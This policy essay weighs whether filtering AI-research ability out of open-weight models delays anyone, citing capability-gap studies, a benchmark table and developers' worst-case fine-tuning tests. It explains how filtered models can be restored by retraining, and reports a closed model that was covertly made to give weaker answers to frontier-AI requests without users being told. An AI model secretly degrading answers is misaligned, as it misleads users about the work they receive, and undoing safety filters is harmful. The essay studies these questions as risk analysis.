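A delay is only useful if somebody uses the time. In cybersecurity, companies can patch their software before attackers get the same tools. In AI research, the time would have to go into rules or technical controls. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter in which 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. A few months might help the people doing that work. But filtering open models doesn't slow down the companies with the strongest closed models, where much of the acceleration that worries the signatories is happening.

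### What people can already download

Nobody has a reason to pay to restore a filtered model if an equally good unfiltered one is free. The Next Web makes the general point: "Restricting one category of capable model does not remove the capability." It adds that Anthropic used this argument in June against the export order on its own models, and that supporters of open weights used it a month later.

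*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

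Other measures give different gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may overstate how capable open models are.

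When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, it published scores on FrontierML, a public machine learning benchmark. Kimi's score comes from an independent leaderboard and the others in the table from Amazon's own runs, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Weights | FrontierML score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 57.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 29.6 |
| Ergo | Open | 24.5 |
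| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous generation | 16.9 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Open | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous generation | 6.4 |

The best closed model scores almost twice as high as the best open one, but two open models already beat the previous generation of closed ones. A filter on a new open model therefore matters only if the model would otherwise be better at AI research than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In symbols,

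benefit of the filter = max(U, A) − max(R, A),

where U is the ability the model would have without the filter, R is its ability after whatever retraining people have done so far, and A is the ability of the best unfiltered open model.

Suppose a new model would score 45 without a filter, scores 10 with one, and could get back to 40 after retraining (all three numbers are invented). With A at 29.6, the filter withholds 15.4 points from the public on the day of release, and 5 points once somebody publishes a restored copy. If the model would have scored only 25 without the filter, the filter withholds nothing, even on release day, because 25 is below A.

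Unfiltered open models can also make restoration easier. Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker, trained its first open model partly on data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A fine-tuner could train a filtered model to imitate worked examples generated by Kimi K3.1 Pro, although imitation alone did little to improve performance on new tasks in the training experiments.

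### If one developer filters, or all of them

If Thinking Machines alone had filtered Inkling 2 Small for AI research, the filter would not have changed what the public can do, because several open models score far higher.

If only the developer of the strongest open model filters, users are set back only as far as the next-best open model. Had Moonshot withheld AI research ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, people could have used Ergo instead, which scores about five points lower on FrontierML. The two models are about three months apart by Raschka's measure, so even a filter that nobody could undo would have delayed users by only about that long.

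If every developer filtered from now on, people would still have the models they have already downloaded, but A would stop rising. Each new generation would be further ahead of the last unfiltered one, so the benefit of filtering would grow with every release, at least until somebody restored one of the new models. The old models would gradually become outdated, both as teachers and as researchers.

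A single developer that refused to filter would undo most of this, and it would have a strong incentive to refuse. It would have the only new open model that was good at machine learning, with none of the damage that filtering does to programming and statistics. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, suggests that Chinese companies publish their weights because that may be the best way to win users from American rivals. A company with that aim has little reason to remove something its users want. Amodei argues that safety testing of open models would need to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because doing so is in its own interest. A shared interest in holding back AI research is harder to see, because the United States and China both regard that research as a source of advantage.

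If every developer compares its release only with existing models, each may correctly conclude that its own adds little risk, even though the releases together can add a lot. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models. Every developer could conclude by the same reasoning that filtering is not worthwhile, even where it would be if they all did it.

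### What developers test before release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had a seven-figure budget for GPU time but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They also used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used a web browser and specially collected data, and the cybersecurity training used 264 hacking challenges.

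Fine-tuning raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. In cybersecurity, any improvement was within the margin of error. Most of the cybersecurity failures were general problems, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. The fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's closed model o3 overall, which contributed to the decision to release the model.

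The researchers did not train the model in AI self-improvement, the third ability that OpenAI tracks. They said gpt-oss was not close to a high level of this ability and a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to raise it much. OpenAI measured the ability in the ordinary model by testing whether it could fix software bugs, reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff and replicate published AI papers. The closed models o3 and o4-mini scored highest.

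This was a reasonable decision for gpt-oss in 2025, but the explanation wouldn't apply to a filtered model. A model with strong general skills might do badly on AI research only because it had never read about machine learning, in which case modest fine-tuning could raise its score a lot. A developer that tested only the released version would learn only how well the filter works before anyone tries to undo it.

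Wallace and colleagues also tested filtering indirectly, by comparing gpt-oss with the closed model o4-mini. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology text from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The closed model had similar general ability and its biology data had not been halved, but it was no better at biology. The researchers suggest that attackers may therefore gain little in the short term from training gpt-oss on more biology text.

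That inference is weak for a strict filter, because halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty of documents to learn any common idea from. The researchers acknowledge that putting the removed documents back might have achieved more than reinforcement learning alone, but they did not try it. This would be the most important test to run on a model filtered for AI research.

Thinking Machines carried out a similar assessment in 2026 for its first open model, which has 975 billion parameters (*Inkling*, 2026). According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company's internal evaluations covered weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse. Four outside organisations looked at general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and cyberattacks, and loss-of-control behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the model to find out the worst it could do. It concluded that publishing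 the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The listed subjects of the internal and outside tests do not include AI research ability.

### Positions on release

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* treats filtering as one of five safeguards, alongside post-training methods, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. In a closed model, the other safeguards back up a weak filter. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor use or control access, and anyone can remove the post-training safeguards by fine-tuning. Open-weight models therefore need filtering more than closed models do, because they have fewer other safeguards to back it up.

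Thinking Machines is also cautious, calling curating training data "an active research question rather than an established solution". Amodei is somewhat more hopeful about modular training, which GRAM uses, as a way to make open models safer.

Few of the companies in this debate openly support a ban on open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Days later, OpenAI signed an industry letter defending open weights. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Amodei says that Anthropic has never wanted a ban and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests. He names cyberattacks, biology and alignment as the risks to test for, so such a rule might not cover AI research ability.

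Thinking Machines would temporarily withhold some weights. It proposes that developers choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports, and reconsider as defences improve.

The industry letter, which Willison says 235 companies signed, argues for open release on the grounds that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates a small number of points of failure. It adds that open weights let many more researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei replies that broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Critics of the closed laboratories, including the White House adviser David Sacks, suspect them of using safety rules to hold back competitors.

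Another objection is that withholding AI research ability would be harmful even if it worked. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in June 2026 that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access. A developer that published a filtered model and kept an unfiltered one for its own researchers would be doing the opposite, and could increase its lead. People who agree with Howard would therefore have a principled reason to undo the filtering and share the result.

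### Three ways to release the same model

Suppose a developer has a new model that, without a filter, would be better at AI research than anything people can download.

A developer that keeps the weights closed doesn't need to filter out the ability to limit what customers do, because it can check their requests. Anthropic did this with Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first weakened the model's answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling users, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company apologised after complaints (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). It announced that it would openly send flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead (Fortune, 2026, follow-up report).

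Anthropic could correct its mistake within days because it still controlled the model. But open models limit what such a restriction can achieve. By December, anyone sent to Opus 4.8 could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores considerably higher on FrontierML. For a closed model, filtering would mainly protect against stolen weights and users who get past the checks. It would also leave the developer's own researchers without the model's AI research ability, unless the developer trained a second version or put that ability in a removable module.

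The developer could instead publish filtered weights. At first, the public would get none of the advantage in AI research that the new model would otherwise have over the best unfiltered model already available. That protection would last until somebody restored the ability and shared the result, or another developer released an equally capable unfiltered model.

Before release, the developer can estimate how much AI research ability publishing the weights would add. It already has the removed text, so it can train a private copy on that text, give it practice on research tasks, and compare it with the best open model. If the restored copy is no better, publishing the weights adds little. If it is much better, the developer should treat the filter as a delay of perhaps a few months and decide whether that is enough. The budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker would probably cover the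 middle estimate of the restoration cost.

A developer could also offer the model for fine-tuning on its own servers before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that customers could fine-tune the model through Tinker while its weights stayed closed. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Amazon listed the model as open-weight on 1 December.

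During the hosted stage, a developer could inspect the training data, limit the amount of training and close accounts. It could also learn how much training customers need to restore the missing ability. But customers of a fine-tuning service train models on their own data, and machine learning code would hardly look suspicious. Tinker supports only LoRA, so its customers' results could understate what someone could do by retraining all the weights.

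A week is enough for some outside testing but not for watching a restoration effort that might take months. A hosted stage of three or four months would tell the developer more. Open models have recently taken about that long to catch up with the best closed ones, so if the model started level with those, the developer might find at the end that publishing the weights added little. That would require somebody else to release an unfiltered model of similar strength. If every other developer was filtering too, the hosted stage would only delay when people could start retraining the weights themselves.
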